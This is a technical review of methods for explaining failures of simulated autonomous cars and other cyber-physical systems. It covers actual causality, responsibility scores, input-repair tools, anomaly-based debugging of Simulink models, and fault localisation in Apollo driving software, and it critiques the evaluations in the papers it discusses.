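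*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the definition, in which a cause can be a set of facts. A set is a cause if its facts and the outcome both occurred, changing only those facts would change the outcome, and changing any smaller part of the set would not. By this definition, the crash has two actual causes, {C} and {A, B}.

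### Needed for the crash, or enough for it

An engineer can also ask which obstacles would have been enough to cause the crash. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash on an otherwise empty track. This crash has two, {A, C} and {B, C}. All three obstacles together also reproduce the crash, but that set isn't minimal.

The two kinds of answer have different uses. Someone who wants more crashes of this sort, for testing or retraining, can put A and C on a track and vary everything else. The actual causes are needed to work out what would have averted the crash, which in this case is removing either C or both A and B.

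Chockler and Halpern turn causes into a score, the degree of responsibility. If at least $k$ other things have to change before the outcome depends on a given fact, the fact's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a fact that isn't a cause scores 0. C scores 1 because nothing else has to change first. A and B each score 1/2. The inventors' own example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters scores 1, but after an 11–0 win each scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote mattered. A low score therefore indicates redundancy, and removing that one obstacle won't help. The scores are not shares of the blame and needn't add up to 1 (in the example they add up to 2).

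In this small example, every obstacle with a positive score also belongs to a sufficient explanation, but that doesn't always hold in real crashes. Yaacov and colleagues show a scene in which removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 averts the crash, so all five score 1. Yet the only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}. The car crashes without obstacle 0 when only 7, 8 and 9 remain, but not when all the other obstacles are present. Some of those others must therefore keep the car from crashing when 0 is absent.

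The equation above can't represent this, because under it an extra obstacle never prevents a crash. "Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 caused the crash" is correct in that those three were sufficient for a crash, but it omits two obstacles without which the actual run would have ended differently. Necessary sets seem better for explaining that run. Elimelech and colleagues computed only sufficient explanations, but they concede that necessary ones may suit failures better and plan to add them.

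### Applying the definitions to a car

Before applying actual causality to simulated cars, researchers used it to explain image classifiers by looking for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification when all the others are black. Elimelech and colleagues adapt this idea by removing obstacles instead of blackening pixels. But unlike a classifier, which receives its whole input at once, a car observes the scene piece by piece, and its steering determines which pieces it observes. They show that using the pixel method unchanged can give wrong explanations.

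The method tries removing only things that a scene can do without. A track always has some curvature, and no value is neutral, so the method leaves the curvature unchanged. Each explanation is therefore implicitly about particular obstacles on a particular track. The method would also hold fixed anything else that affects the whole scene, such as the time of day. It couldn't identify dusk as the cause of a failure, so an engineer who suspected dusk would have to vary the time of day separately.

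The explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash. When a car crashes early, the obstacles near the end of the track can't have contributed, but a search over all obstacles might still return one of them. Elimelech and colleagues keep the undetected obstacles in the causal model, however, because these can prevent a set of obstacles from reproducing the crash. For instance, with fewer obstacles in its way, the car may take a new path and hit one that it didn't reach in the original run.

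The edited run also has to end in the same type of crash. In one of Elimelech and colleagues' examples, the car still crashes after the second obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If any crash counted as the same outcome, the remaining obstacles would be accepted as an explanation of a crash they didn't reproduce. Requiring an identical trajectory would be too strict, because removing almost any obstacle shifts the path a little, so only the full scene would qualify. They leave the user to define a criterion between these two. For the car, they suggest treating two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

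How the outcome is defined affects whether an object counts as a cause. Suppose another obstacle, D, stands right behind C, so that without C the car would have hit D. C is a but-for cause if only hitting C counts as the same outcome, but not if any crash does. The narrower definition surely gives the answer an engineer wants about the crash, but it also gives C a score of 1 even though removing C only replaces one collision with another. Before treating a removal as a remedy, the engineer should check that the edited run satisfies the requirement.

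Nobody has worked out a standard definition of "the same failure" for requirements that don't involve collisions. If a car fails by following too closely, the user has to decide whether the same violation three seconds later counts as the same failure.

### How many simulations the search takes

The $n$ observed obstacles have $2^n$ subsets, and the straightforward algorithm simulates each subset and returns the smallest one that reproduces the crash. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that even deciding whether a given fact is an actual cause is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so a fast exact method that works in general is unlikely to exist.

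Elimelech and colleagues' alternative is guided by each obstacle's estimated responsibility for the crash. It first makes a fixed number of random edits, each removing some of the observed obstacles. If an edit changes the outcome, the removed group is a candidate cause. The algorithm discards groups that contain a smaller candidate, and an obstacle's estimated responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it. The algorithm then adds obstacles to the track in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs. In the example with A, B and C, it would place C first, which would not cause a crash, and then add A, which would reproduce the crash. An optional last step simulates every subset of the placed obstacles, in case a smaller one is enough to reproduce the crash.

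They compared the methods on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car along a track using laser scans. Eight crashes came from each of the four difficulty levels. The guided searches in this table include the random edits and the last step.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
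| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

*Median number of simulated runs per crash*

The guided search matched the exhaustive search in quality, with a median of two or three obstacles per explanation at every level. Skipping the last step saves many runs, but the median explanation then has between 5 and 9.5 obstacles, most of them unnecessary.

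Elimelech and colleagues write that the guided search with the last step needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one, but their results contradict this for 6 obstacles, for 9 obstacles with 200 or 300 samples, and for 15 obstacles with 100 samples. In the 15-obstacle case, the extra runs come from the last step, which simulates $2^k$ selections if the ranking places $k$ obstacles before the crash recurs. The median $k$ was 7.5 after 200 samples but 9.5 after 100, and two extra obstacles quadruple the number of selections. Using 100 fewer runs for the ranking therefore added nearly a thousand runs to the last step.

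The exhaustive search's run counts also vary widely around their median of 1,152. Each count is a power of two, and the median of eight numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, so those two must be 256 and 2,048. In half of these crashes, then, the car had observed at most eight of the 15 obstacles, and the exhaustive search finished within 256 runs. The guided search can hardly beat that after using 200 runs on samples. In the other half, the car had observed at least eleven obstacles, and the exhaustive search took at least 2,048 runs. The choice of search should therefore depend on how many obstacles the car observed, which the engineer knows from the original run. Up to about eight, the exhaustive search makes sense because it gives a guaranteed answer.

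In a realistic simulator, even 399 runs would take about 86 hours on one machine at 13 minutes each, the average in Foster and colleagues' CARLA scenarios, although several machines can share the random edits. Delta debugging, an older technique from software testing, may complete the last step in fewer runs. It repeatedly shrinks a failing input for as long as the failure persists. Removing one obstacle at a time from nine candidates takes about nine runs per pass, rather than 512. However, it can stop at a set where removing any single obstacle prevents the failure, even though removing two together would preserve it. This could happen here because extra obstacles sometimes prevent a crash.

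### Moving obstacles rather than removing them

When five obstacles all score 1, the ranking gives no reason to place any of them before the others. Yaacov and colleagues break such ties by allowing obstacles to move. Their distance-weighted responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the original scene and the closest edited scene that changes the outcome through a minimal cause involving this obstacle. If a nudge is enough, $d$ is small and the score is close to 1.

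For the crash with five tied obstacles, they estimated the new scores from 200 random edits. The last column follows from the formula.

| Obstacle | Old score | New score | Distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which make up the sufficient explanation, have the three highest scores. A search that places obstacles in descending order of score finds the explanation after three runs and then only has to check its subsets. The scores also give some information beyond the search order, because the crash evidently depended on the exact position of obstacle 8.

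The scores are still rough estimates. Each random edit can move several obstacles at once, and if the outcome changes, the algorithm credits all of them unless it has already found a smaller group among them. An obstacle that played no part in the failure could therefore get a high score because it happened to move along with obstacle 8.

When the distance counts the changed variables, the new score ranks the obstacles in the same order as the old one but gives different values. A single change gives $d = 1$ and a score of 1/2, where the old definition gives 1. Yaacov and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the old score a special case of the new one, but this doesn't affect the search, which uses only the order.

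The evaluation is much larger than the earlier one, with 100 crashes on each of twelve tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more general driving simulator. Each crash involved 10 to 14 obstacles, all of which the car had observed, so an exhaustive search would take between 1,024 and 16,384 runs per crash. Yaacov and colleagues report that the new ranking consistently needed fewer runs on average than the old one, often by a wide margin.

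They also looked at all the sufficient explanations of each crash. At each position in the ranking, they recorded the share of explanations whose obstacles had all appeared by then, and they used the area under the resulting curve as the score, where higher is better. Over the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, the average score was 0.17 with the old ranking and 0.34 with the new. The new ranking scored higher in 74 combinations and tied, to two decimals, in the other. The paper doesn't compare either ranking with a random order, which would score around 0.2 if every explanation had three obstacles, and less if explanations were larger. The old ranking may therefore have been hardly better than chance at this task.

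The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scenes. Yaacov and colleagues mostly measured how far each obstacle had moved. As a check, they repeated the experiments with the Chamfer distance, which compares each obstacle with the nearest one in the other scene, and got similar results. If two identical obstacles swap places, the first distance is large but the Chamfer distance is zero. Choosing a distance is harder when the edits include more than positions, because someone has to decide how to weigh a change of colour, for example, against a change of position.

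### Inputs that change during the run

For a signal such as the throttle, the possible causes are its values at different times. Engineers usually describe the signal with a few control points, each setting its value for one stretch of the run.

Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (*Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017) examined how far the control points can move before a failure disappears, using a model of an automatic transmission with a single throttle signal. In the failing run, the speed exceeded 120 km/h and the engine exceeded 4,500 revolutions per minute. When they varied one control point at a time, only the fifth seemed to matter, and even that could take any value from 20 to 100. When they varied all of them together, the second, third, fifth and sixth had to stay within narrow ranges for the failure to persist. Varying one point at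 a time doesn't reveal this because the unchanged values keep the failure going, much as they did for obstacles A and B.

They compute a box, meaning a range for every control point such that nearly any combination of values within the ranges still fails. They propose a box from earlier simulations and accept it only if 1,300 fresh random samples from it all fail. If 1% of the box were harmless, the chance of this would be $0.99^{1300}$, about two in a million. The seventh control point could vary freely. It took effect only after the simulation ended, so any other result would have indicated a bug.

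Diwakaran and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas controller with 111 inputs. In one failing run, the patient's blood glucose rose far too high. The box restricts only four inputs: the time and size of the first meal, the time of the second, and the ratio that sets the insulin dose for a given amount of carbohydrate. The other 107, including 103 values for sensor noise, could take any value. This is a stronger claim than a sufficient explanation, which guarantees the failure only when everything else is absent.

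The same controller also failed by infusing insulin when glucose was already low. The box around this failure was tiny, so small changes to the inputs made the failure disappear. Diwakaran and colleagues note that engineers may dismiss such failures as unlikely or as artefacts of the model. A narrow box doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it is a reason to look at other failures first. The method takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 simulations for each pancreas failure before any box is tested.

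### DeCaF: repairing the input

Ghazal and colleagues' tool DeCaF looks for a small change to the input signals that turns a failing run into a passing one. It searches for control-point changes that its learned model predicts will work, and replays each candidate in the simulator. It then summarises up to seven changes for the same failure in an assertion, a kind of environment assumption.

Replaying the proposed changes in the simulator is necessary to catch wrong explanations. With one combination of methods, a genetic algorithm guided by a random forest, DeCaF proposed a change for all 402 failing tests, but on average across the three systems, only 70% of the failures had a proposal that worked in the simulator. An explanation taken directly from the learned model would have been wrong for the other 30%.

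Ghazal and colleagues illustrate the tool with a transmission model whose engine must stay under 4,750 revolutions per minute. The run lasts 50 seconds, with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake. DeCaF lowers the first and sixth throttle values and raises the second brake value, which leads to this assertion:

| Signal | Interval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0 to 7.14 s | at most 54.5 |
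| Throttle | 35.71 to 42.86 s | at most 59.3 |
| Brake | 16.67 to 33.33 s | at least 212.3 |

The paper gives 42.46 as the end of the second interval, but six sevenths of 50 is 42.86. Its formal definition also divides the run by the number of control points minus one, which would make each throttle interval 8.33 seconds long and leave no time for the last control point. The example divides the run into seven equal pieces, which is the sensible choice for a signal that stays constant between changes.

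The example has a more serious problem. The text describes the failure as the engine exceeding its limit within 10 seconds. If the requirement covers only those 10 seconds, as this suggests, no change after 16 seconds could have averted the failure. The lower throttle in the first 7 seconds must then have averted it alone, and the other two changes are unnecessary. An engineer who took the assertion at face value might start investigating the brake.

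Ghazal and colleagues test for superfluous changes by restoring one input signal at a time to its failing values and simulating again. If the failure returns, they count the change as necessary. In the example, restoring the brake would show that changing it was unnecessary. But restoring the throttle brings back both of its original values at once, so the test can't detect that the sixth value was irrelevant.

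They evaluated six configurations of DeCaF on the transmission, an adaptive cruise control and a chain of five cars in which each follows the one ahead. These three are the most informative:

| How DeCaF searches for a change | Failures repaired | Changes that were necessary | Inputs meeting the assertion that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing test, with a decision-tree model | 82% | 55% | 71% |
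| Genetic algorithm, with a random forest | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Random changes, with a decision-tree model | 55% | 86% | 89% |

The most successful configuration takes the most similar test that counts as passing and offers it as the repair. On the transmission and the cruise control, its repairs altered every control point. These repairs are valid but hardly minimal, so the engineer still has to work out which difference mattered. On the chain of cars, only 13% of its changes were necessary.

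The middle column is probably too favourable as well. The cruise control scores 100% in every configuration. If the acceleration of the car ahead is its only input, that score is guaranteed, because restoring the only changed signal recreates the original failing test. Without the cruise control, the average for the first row would be 33%.

Ghazal and colleagues describe the assertions as useful hints that don't guarantee correct behaviour. With the best-performing search, about three in ten inputs that satisfied the assertion still failed, even though the test varied only the control points that the repair had changed. Engineers also don't always control the input. In the cruise control example, the assertion is that the car ahead doesn't slow down by more than 0.5 m/s² during the first 5 seconds. Engineers can't arrange that on a road, but they can infer that the controller handles early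 braking badly and should look for the fault there.

Ghazal and colleagues have not yet shown that DeCaF works on a system with a trained network, since they don't describe one in any of their three models. Nothing in the method rules out such a system, but if the system used a camera, DeCaF would have to change semantic features over time instead of pixels.

### When the edited run misleads

All these methods compare runs and select extremes, so random variation in the simulator affects them badly. The exhaustive search returns the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. Suppose the car has observed ten obstacles and each of the 1,024 possible subsets has a 1% chance of reproducing the crash by accident. About ten will do so, and the search may well return the smallest of these as the explanation. The guided search keeps the highest score each obstacle has ever received, so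 a single run that avoids the crash by chance is enough to give a responsibility of 1 to an obstacle that played no part in the crash.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each edited run, but thirty repetitions would turn the 399 runs above into about 12,000. The definition of a cause also needs extending, because an obstacle in a stochastic system may only make the crash more likely. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that the original definition covers only deterministic systems and adopts a probabilistic version from the philosophical literature.

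A further assumption is that removing one obstacle doesn't change the others. This is true of boxes on a track but not of traffic. Suppose the car ahead brakes for a pedestrian, and our car runs into it. If the engineer removes the pedestrian and lets the simulator run freely, the car ahead doesn't brake, there is no crash, and the pedestrian counts as a cause. If the simulator replays the other car's recorded motion, the crash still happens and the pedestrian doesn't count as a cause. Both results are valid, because the free simulation includes the pedestrian's influence on everyone, while the replay isolates our car's reaction to the pedestrian. An engineer who is debugging our car may well prefer the replay. The causal models of Elimelech and Yaacov have no arrows between obstacles, so they can't represent this difference, and both sets of experiments used obstacle courses.

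The obstacle models also leave out the order of events. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Chockler and Halpern show that a model with variables only for the two throws gives Suzy and Billy a responsibility of 1/2 each. When variables for whose rock hits the bottle are added, Billy's responsibility drops to zero. The obstacle models are like the simpler model. If the car swerved because of A and detected B only when it was already turning, both still score 1/2. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that modeling the temporal order would be more accurate, but say that explanations would then take much more computation. The trace of the original run can often settle the question, because it shows whether the steering began before B came into view.

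Finally, editing can produce a scene that would never occur. Random shifts can push one obstacle into another. Removing all but three cars from a busy street can leave a picture unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may fail because the scene is strange rather than because of those cars. To address a version of this problem, Halpern and Pearl also considered a stricter definition with a list of allowable settings, which excludes unreasonable contingencies such as Billy throwing and missing when he is perfectly accurate. In the more detailed model of the bottle, this restriction lowers Suzy's responsibility from 1 to 1/2. For simulated driving, a Scenic program could supply the list. Its constraints already define which scenes are reasonable, so the search could discard any edited scene that violates them before simulating it.

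## Which component is at fault?

An engineer who has traced a crash to the billboard behind the van still has to find and repair the component that handled the scene badly, because real roads have billboards. The most direct way to find it is to replace components one at a time and rerun the scene. When that is impractical or no suitable replacement is available, the engineer has to search recorded runs for the point where something first went wrong.

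### Replacing one component at a time

In a replacement test, the engineer replaces one component with a trusted substitute, leaves the scene and the rest of the system unchanged, and simulates again. To test perception, the engineer replaces its output with the true gap from the simulator. The TaxiNet team ruled out its controller as the cause this way. A simulator has no true brake command, so testing a controller requires another controller that the engineer already trusts, such as an older design or a planner that is too slow for a real car.

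Suppose our car drives at 20 m/s towards a parked van and must stop at least 5 m away. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. The controller starts to brake when the network's estimate of the gap falls to $D$, and the network overestimates the gap by $e$. The car therefore stops with $D - e - 25$ metres to spare. The trusted controller uses $D = 40$ m. Four versions of the car all fail, for different reasons:

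| $D$ | $e$ | Original | True gap supplied | Trusted controller | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 12 m | hits the van | 8 m | 3 m | 15 m |
| 28 m | 5 m | hits the van | 3 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 33 m | 5 m | 3 m | 8 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 28 m | 12 m | hits the van | 3 m | 3 m | 15 m |

*Final gap to the van*

With $D = 33$ and $e = 12$, the controller avoids the failure only when it receives the true gap. Even the more cautious controller fails with an error of 12 m, so the network needs repair.

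With $D = 28$ and $e = 5$, only switching to the trusted controller helps. The original controller stops too late even with perfect perception, so retraining the network wouldn't help in this scene. The result shows only that the network's error fits within the trusted controller's margin, not that the network is good.

With $D = 33$ and $e = 5$, replacing either the network or the controller prevents the failure. Both are then but-for causes with a responsibility of 1, so the test can't distinguish between them. The same may have been true of the traffic-cone crash. The design may settle the question if it limits the network's error. If the limit is 6 m, the controller is at fault, but if it is 3 m, the network is. Without such a limit, the engineer can make the cheaper repair.

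With $D = 28$ and $e = 12$, replacing both components prevents the failure, but replacing only one does not. Each fault would have caused a failure by itself, like obstacles A and B in the previous section, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. An engineer who replaces one component at a time sees no improvement from either and may wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. If the run fails even with both replaced, the cause is somewhere else, for example in the brakes, the requirement, or a scene that nobody could have driven safely.

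All these verdicts depend on the choice of substitute. In the third row, a trusted controller that began braking at 34 m would stop 4 m from the van and fail, making the original failure look like the network's fault alone. A controller that never starts the car would avert every collision, so the comparison is meaningful only if the substitute brings the car into the same situation. Supplying the true gap can also remove the network's image-processing delay along with its error. Delaying the true value by the same amount shows whether the error or the delay mattered.

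Five replaceable components give 31 combinations to try, which is manageable in a fast simulator. Finding trusted substitutes is usually harder. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) names two diagnosis tools, ADSDx and RVPlayer, that substitute ground truth and simulate repeatedly. It presents a tool designed to avoid that overhead.

### Counting which parts were active

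Spectrum-based fault localisation needs no substitutes. It records which parts of a program each test executes, and it gives a high score to parts that are active mainly in failing tests. One common formula is the Tarantula score. If a part is active in $f$ of $F$ failing runs and in $p$ of $P$ passing runs, its score is

$$\frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}$$

A block that is active in 8 of 10 failing runs and 10 of 90 passing runs scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.11), or about 0.88. The score uses shares instead of counts so that the 90 passing runs don't outweigh the 10 failing ones.

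In a control loop, the perception network, the controller and the brakes all run at every step of every simulation, so both shares are 1 and every component scores 0.5. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in full driving programs, where most modules execute in every scenario, so a trace covers much of the code and doesn't localise the fault.

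The method can still work on anything that happens in some runs but not others, such as taking a branch in the controller's code, reading a row of a lookup table, or changing gear. It can also use a condition on a signal, such as "the estimated gap jumps by more than 5 m between two pictures". But someone has to think of the condition first, and the scores are only as informative as the list of candidates.

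A component can also score high because it responds to the fault rather than causing it. If emergency braking comes on in all 10 failing runs and in 5 of the 90 passing ones, it scores 0.95, more than the block above, although it may be the only part of the car working correctly. Small counts can also make scores misleading, since a part that was active in a single failing run and never in a passing one gets the maximum score of 1.

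In *CPSDebug*, Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) report that spectrum-based methods have been about as accurate on models of physical systems as on ordinary software. They object that the ranked list these methods produce doesn't help an engineer judge whether a suspicious part is faulty or see how its error spread to other parts. Spectrum-based methods also use only the pass or fail verdict. Some of the same researchers had earlier combined this approach with the temporal implicants of Ferrère and colleagues, which add when the cause of the violation first appears.

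### Learning what normal looks like

CPSDebug learns how the internal signals behave in passing runs, then looks for the first departures from that behavior in a failing run. It works on Simulink models, which engineers build by connecting blocks.

CPSDebug records every internal signal, the row in use in each lookup table, and the transitions each state machine takes. An STL monitor sorts the runs into passing and failing. A program called Daikon then searches the passing runs for properties that always held. From the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0), for example, it could infer that the two values add up to 4. Daikon discards properties that could easily have held by chance. CPSDebug then checks the failing run against the remaining properties, notes when each signal first violated one, groups the violations by time, and marks the blocks they came from.

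The main case study is a model of an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Each of the two elevators has two actuators, so that one can take over from the other. The researchers recorded 361 internal signals. To remove near-duplicates, they dropped one signal from every pair with a correlation above 0.99, which left 121. They then used Daikon to learn 96 properties from 149 passing runs. In the failing run, one position sensor on the left side broke at 2 s and another at 4 s.

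| First violation | Block | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 s | Measurement of the left inner actuator's position | 5 |
| 2.03 s | Position monitoring and the controller | 9 |
| 3.99–4.00 s | Measurement of the left outer actuator's position | 5 |

The elevator stopped following the pilot's command only after 4 s. An explanation based on the output alone would therefore start there and miss the first broken sensor, which the backup had hidden for two seconds. CPSDebug puts the violations at 1.99 and 2.03 s into one snapshot and the later ones into another, so an engineer can follow the trouble from the sensor to the controller. (The paper's description of the experiment has the two sensors breaking in the opposite order, but its results and discussion agree with the table.)

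The order of the anomalies does not prove what caused the failure. The system tolerates any single fault, so repairing either sensor should have averted this failure. CPSDebug lists both sensors but does not establish that repairing one would have been enough. In another example, three sensors fail and the backup fully masks the fault in the third. CPSDebug flags all three, which is useful for maintenance, but a replacement test would show that the third sensor did not contribute to the violation.

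The researchers tried three classes of fault: several hardware faults at once, a wrong entry in a lookup table, and a wrong condition for changing state. The last two were in a model of an automatic transmission, which has 51 variables, while the aircraft model has 426. They also added a second learning tool, Timed k-Tail, which learns the order in which a state machine enters its states and how long it stays in each.

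| Fault | Suspicious variables with Daikon | Added by Timed k-Tail | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two position sensors (aircraft) | 17 | 15 | Daikon |
| Low pressure in two hydraulic systems (aircraft) | 44 | 15 | Daikon |
| Wrong entry in the engine table (transmission) | 4 | 2 | Daikon |
| Wrong condition for changing state (transmission) | 1 | 2 | Timed k-Tail only |

Daikon missed the last fault because it learns only properties that hold at every moment. The wrong condition altered the timing of the state machine's transitions, but the states themselves stayed ordinary. Timed k-Tail caught the fault and ran quickly. On the aircraft model, its learning, checking and file conversion took about 56 seconds, compared with 501 seconds for Daikon's learning alone and 654 seconds for the simulations. Converting the files for Daikon took another 2,063 seconds, which Bartocci and colleagues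 attribute to an inefficient prototype.

The criterion for "found" is generous, since the explanation only had to include a variable from the output of the faulty block, even if it also included 43 others. Four faults is also a very small sample, and Bartocci and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they had injected the faults by hand and used only one failing test per explanation. In the sensor example, the signal that CPSDebug leads to comes from the block where they injected the fault. Passing runs of the aircraft model contained no injected faults, so switching one on was bound to look unusual, whereas a real design defect has no such switch.

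Neither paper describes a neural network in its models, and a network would make the task harder. For example, if a network estimates the gap to a van as 30 m when the true gap is 15 m, the estimate is wrong even though 30 m is a normal value. CPSDebug looks for relations among signals of the same block, so an engineer would have to add a block that subtracts the true gap from the estimate. Daikon could then learn that the error stayed between, say, −2 and 3 m in passing runs. But a single range for all distances would be too strict far from the van or too lenient close to it.

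The other difficulty is that a trained network has the same defects in every run. If it always overestimates the gap at dusk but the car usually stays safe anyway, the passing runs will contain the overestimate and CPSDebug will learn it as normal. This doesn't always defeat the method, since the transmission experiments included passing runs of a faulty model and the tool still found both faults. It probably works best when the fault appears mainly in failing runs.

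### Driving software: the trigger outside and the setting inside

A complete driving program is a chain of modules that exchange messages. Perception detects the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing heavy-vehicle software, cites a study of 221 bugs in robotics software as a reason to examine the components together. In that study, failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file.

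After an accident, *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for a triggering entity outside the car and a misconfiguration, or badly chosen setting, inside it. ROCAS replays the accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. It then keeps the original surroundings and searches for the smallest change to the car's settings that prevents the accident. In both searches, the traffic or the car must behave almost as before until shortly before the accident because, as Feng and colleagues point out, freezing the car would otherwise count as a solution.

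| Accident | Change outside the car | Change inside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a slowly moving car as stationary and hits it | Other car's speed: 0.98 → 1.2 m/s | Speed limit for "stationary": 0.99 → 0.5 |
| Stops behind two stationary vehicles despite having room to pass | Position of one vehicle: 14.42 → 14.37 | Sideways clearance: 0.6 → 0.2 |
| Stops in a roundabout because of a red truck | Truck removed | Braking threshold: 0.1 → 0.2 |
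| Stops for a traffic light that doesn't apply to it | Light: red → green | Braking threshold: 0.1 → 0.9 |

In the first accident, the other car was moving at 0.98 m/s, and the program treated anything below 0.99 m/s as stationary. Raising the speed or lowering the limit would make the program treat the car as moving, so both are but-for causes. ROCAS separates trigger from misconfiguration by where the change is made, without assigning blame to either. That is reasonable for debugging, since the engineer can change only the settings.

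Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, has 1,114 settings, so ROCAS first narrows the search to one module. It compares the accident run with the accident-free run from the first search, computing the share of fields in each message channel that differ at each moment. Some fields always differ because of noise, so ROCAS looks for a sudden rise in that share. It then works back from the control module, following connections where a rise in one part comes within 3 seconds after a rise in the part before it, and selects the module that deviated first.

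Feng and colleagues say this removes 85.8% of the settings from the search on average. That figure matches the unweighted average over Apollo's four main modules, including control, although they traced none of their accident types to control. For planning, to which they traced half of the accident types, the reduction is 80%. This is still worthwhile, because a search through the settings of all modules found nothing within 12 hours.

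Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 known accidents of 12 types, in Apollo and a research system called LAV. It found the trigger for all 12 types and the misconfiguration for 10. In one of the other two types, vehicles hit the self-driving car from the side or behind while it was stationary. In the other, the car had no feasible route and wandered off the road. Both problems arose because the systems lacked a feature for the situation, not because of a setting. They report the results by type, and three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the evidence behind "10 of 12" is less varied than the number of accidents suggests.

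Preventing an accident by changing a setting is also weak evidence that the old setting was wrong. In the roundabout, a neural network estimated the probability that the car should brake at around 0.2 because the red truck resembled a red light, and the program braked at anything above 0.1. A better network would have prevented the stop just as well as a higher threshold, but ROCAS searches only the settings, so it never suggests retraining. For the wrongly observed traffic light, it raised the threshold to 0.9, which could make the car ignore real red lights. Feng and colleagues ran 200 regression tests, and every new configuration completed more missions than the old one. However, they made these tests by slightly altering the original runs, so the tests are a poor check on whether the car still stops at real red lights. They acknowledge that ROCAS can help fine-tune a setting but doesn't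 fix the underlying problem.

The second accident in the table raises a doubt about the requirement. A clearance of 0.2 lets the car pass the two vehicles, but there may have been a good reason for the original 0.6. The change outside the car is also very small. Feng and colleagues note that two runs with identical set-ups can differ, so the car may have avoided the accident by chance.

### Diagnosis from a recording

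ACAV, another tool from 2024, analyses Apollo's recorded messages and doesn't rerun anything. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, first cut away the parts of a recording that are unrelated to the accident. On 110 simulated accidents, this removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones. For each remaining suspicious frame, the tool then asks these questions in order:

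1. Did the car decide to ignore the other vehicle?
2. Did it predict the wrong path for it?
3. Did it make a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. If the plan was safe, did the car fail to follow it, for example because it skidded?

To answer the second question, ACAV compares the predicted path with where the other vehicle actually went later in the recording. This doesn't require a simulator, but it is less reliable in dense traffic, where the other driver may have changed course because of something the autonomous car did. Checking prediction before planning keeps ACAV from attributing an accident to the planner alone when the plan was based on bad information. In one accident, for example, Apollo overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict the path of a second vehicle, and it was less than 14 m from the second vehicle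 when it finally predicted correctly and decided to yield.

ACAV found causal events in 103 of the 110 accidents. Every accident happened in rain or snow, and in all 103 the car going out of control was one of the causal events. An event that occurs in every accident doesn't help distinguish one accident from another, and the same is true of a component that runs at every step.

The more demanding test used 1,206 accidents from versions of Apollo in which the researchers had planted known faults. ACAV was right in 96.4% of the accidents with prediction faults and 85.7% of those with planning faults. It missed the intended cause in 142 accidents, though it found related events in 105 of these. For instance, a fault that made the car overtake everything near it also made it drive faster and skid. Many of the faults were blatant, such as ignoring every other vehicle, and Sun and colleagues concede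 that they don't reflect real ones. Planning faults also accounted for 77% of the accidents, so a tool that always picked planning would have named the right module that often, although ACAV had the harder task of naming the event.

Such proportions depend on how the researchers collected the failures. *MoDitector* (2025), which presents a tool for generating failures caused by a chosen module, warns that an ordinary search may mostly find failures from whichever module is least robust. A finding that most failures come from planning therefore partly reflects the search method. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports such a concentration in planning across the literature.

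### From the module to the code

Identifying the faulty module still leaves a lot of code to inspect. Apollo's prediction module, for example, has over 29,000 lines. HINT, a tool built by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to trace a failed run to the faulty piece of code using language models.

An STL monitor first finds the interval in which the run violates its requirement. A language model receives a description of the scene around that interval, proposes modules that might be responsible, and checks each against the recorded messages. It must classify an anomaly as the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or a coincidence. If the classification is correct, this avoids the mistake in the emergency-braking example. HINT then compares the documented behavior of each relevant piece of code with its actual behavior and ranks the mismatches.

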